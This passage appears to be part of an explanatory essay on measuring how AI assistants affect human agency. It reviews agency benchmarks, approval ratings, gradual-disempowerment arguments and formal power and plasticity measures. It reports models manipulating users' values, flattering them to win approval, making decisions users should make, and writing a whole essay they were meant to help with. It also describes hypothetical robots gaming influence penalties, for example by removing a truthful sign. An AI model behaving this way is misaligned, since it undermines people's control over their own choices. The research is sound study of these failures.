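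The study measures outcomes rather than capacities. By its definition, a prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values is empowered within it. Someone in the hall who knows that only door A is unlocked, and goes in for their own reasons, therefore isn't situationally disempowered, even though they have 0 bits of choice. Someone with four unlocked doors has 2 bits of choice but is situationally disempowered if they believe a lie about room A. The researchers worked from single transcripts, which contain little evidence of what else a person could have done. We therefore can't use the study's rates to determine whether using Claude raised or lowered people's power as the formal measures define it.

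### Testing the assistants

Benchmarks can test how assistants behave without observing real users. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models, the newest from 2025, on six behaviours that the researchers expect to support people's ability to shape their own future. Each model answered 500 simulated requests per behaviour, and a language model marked the answers against a list of faults.

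| Behaviour | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% | 12 older models scored under 10%, four of the newest 62–81% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | 42.1% | Anthropic's models averaged 25.1%, Meta's 56.2% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% | xAI's models did best, at 50.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% | xAI's models averaged 17.8%, Anthropic's 59.5% |
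| Encouraging learning | 33.5% | The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 62.0% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% | Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%, Claude 3.5 Haiku 93.5% |

Newer models were much better at asking questions, but Anthropic's newer models were much worse at turning down requests to act as a user's partner or close friend. Models therefore don't reliably become more supportive of people's agency as their general abilities improve.

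The value manipulation test is closest to Lukes's concern. A simulated user has an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, and must choose between it and something conventional, such as money. Models lose points for steering the user towards the conventional option. This tests whether a model respects an unusual want in one reply, which is quite different from testing whether it gradually reshapes ordinary wants.

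When 468 people rated 900 of the responses, the automated marker's scores agreed with their average rating (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) more closely than individual raters agreed with one another (0.32). This gives the marker some support, but it also shows how little people agree about what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to use the scores as targets.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports preliminary results for ten models, including some from 2026, in 48,540 longer simulated conversations designed to pressure the models. On agency and purpose, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 56.0% of tests and avoided the undesirable one in 43.9%. On learning, the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%.

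Some failures appeared only after several turns. One model gave a balanced framework for deciding about a job offer, but when the user pressed for an answer, it told them to turn the offer down. Another first asked for a student's own ideas but eventually wrote the whole essay. The MIT Media Lab cautions, however, that a model can pass these tests without making its users more autonomous.

### What approval can reveal

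The student with the finished essay may give the AI a thumbs-up. An immediate rating mostly shows that someone liked the conversation, perhaps because the AI helped them, flattered them, or changed what they wanted to fit its advice. A later rating is better because it can include regret, but people who still hold a false belief may not feel regret yet. No rating shows what someone could have done if they had wanted something else.

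Ignoring approval altogether would be a mistake, though, because whoever overrules it has to claim to know people's real wants better than they do. An AI with permission to do that would have even more influence over them. *Who's in Charge?* also allows that high ratings may reflect a real desire to defer, and adults sometimes choose to give up authority in a relationship. It would help to explain to people, some time after a conversation, how the AI had influenced them, and then ask whether they were glad of it.

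Approval may be least informative about slow changes across a whole society. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI systems outcompete people in work and culture, people will become less central to the economy and other institutions, and less able to keep those institutions aligned with human values. This could happen even if everyone's beliefs stayed accurate and their choices stayed authentic.

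*Who's in Charge?* suggests an earlier stage, in which teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams mostly pass on the AI's judgements, important work may drift away from human values while people still seem to be doing it. The same problem affects safeguards. Oberman points out that the institutions that would cap an AI's influence are made up of people who use AI, so the AI might influence the cap.

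### Putting influence into the formulas

A designer could also measure how much the AI affects the person. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent's *plasticity*, roughly how much its observations influence its actions, and proves that this equals the empowerment of the agent's environment. If the robot names one of four rooms at random each morning and the person always goes there, 2 bits pass from the robot to the person. The designer could subtract this number from the robot's reward.

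But people need to be influenced by true information. In the lobby where a coin toss decides which door leads to the garden, reading the sign adds 1 bit of information to a person's choice, and that bit gives them control. A robot penalized for influencing people would have a reason to take the sign down. The 2025 paper also proves that an agent's plasticity and its own empowerment can conflict. A person who ignores everything can't tell which door leads to the garden, but one who always repeats the robot's last suggestion adds no information of their own. The number of bits doesn't distinguish a sign from a sales pitch, so someone would still have to judge what the robot said.

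Comparing people's performance with and without the AI could reveal the loss of skill that Oberman's model omits. His formula already starts from what the person could initially achieve alone, and researchers could measure this again later. Suppose a driver finds the way 80% of the time before getting an assistant. A year later, they succeed 95% of the time with it and 60% without it. Measuring only assisted performance would show a gain of 15 points, even though the driver's success rate without the assistant has dropped by 20. Researchers would need a comparison group, because skills also fade for other reasons.

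Not every such loss matters. *Who's in Charge?* doesn't count people as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. An AI penalised for every lost skill would have a reason to make people practise skills they are happy to lose. The comparison also wouldn't show a change in what people want, because someone the robot has persuaded to love room A can still find every other room unaided.

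When a person's wants change, designers have to decide which wants count. Suppose the person arrived wanting room B, but the robot's praise of room A has made them want A instead. Going to A fails their original wants but satisfies their present ones. Judging by present wants rewards the robot for persuasion, while judging by original wants would count against a teacher who gives a pupil a love of music. Designers could instead use the wants the person would have had without the robot, but nobody can observe those. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al.) finds no definition of alignment that avoids this kind of difficulty.

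Individual power avoids this decision by treating all goals alike. But the problem comes back if the robot gives more weight to goals it thinks the person has, which Heitzig and Potham suggest as a middle course. Suppose the person wants only room B and can reach it half the time, while they could reach A with certainty. With all the weight on B and ζ = 2, their power is log₂ 0.25 = −2 bits. If the robot talks them into wanting only A and updates the weights, their power rises to 0 bits, even though their access to the rooms hasn't improved. Designers could update the weights only from evidence that the robot hasn't influenced, but a person who has lived with the robot for years might provide very little such evidence.
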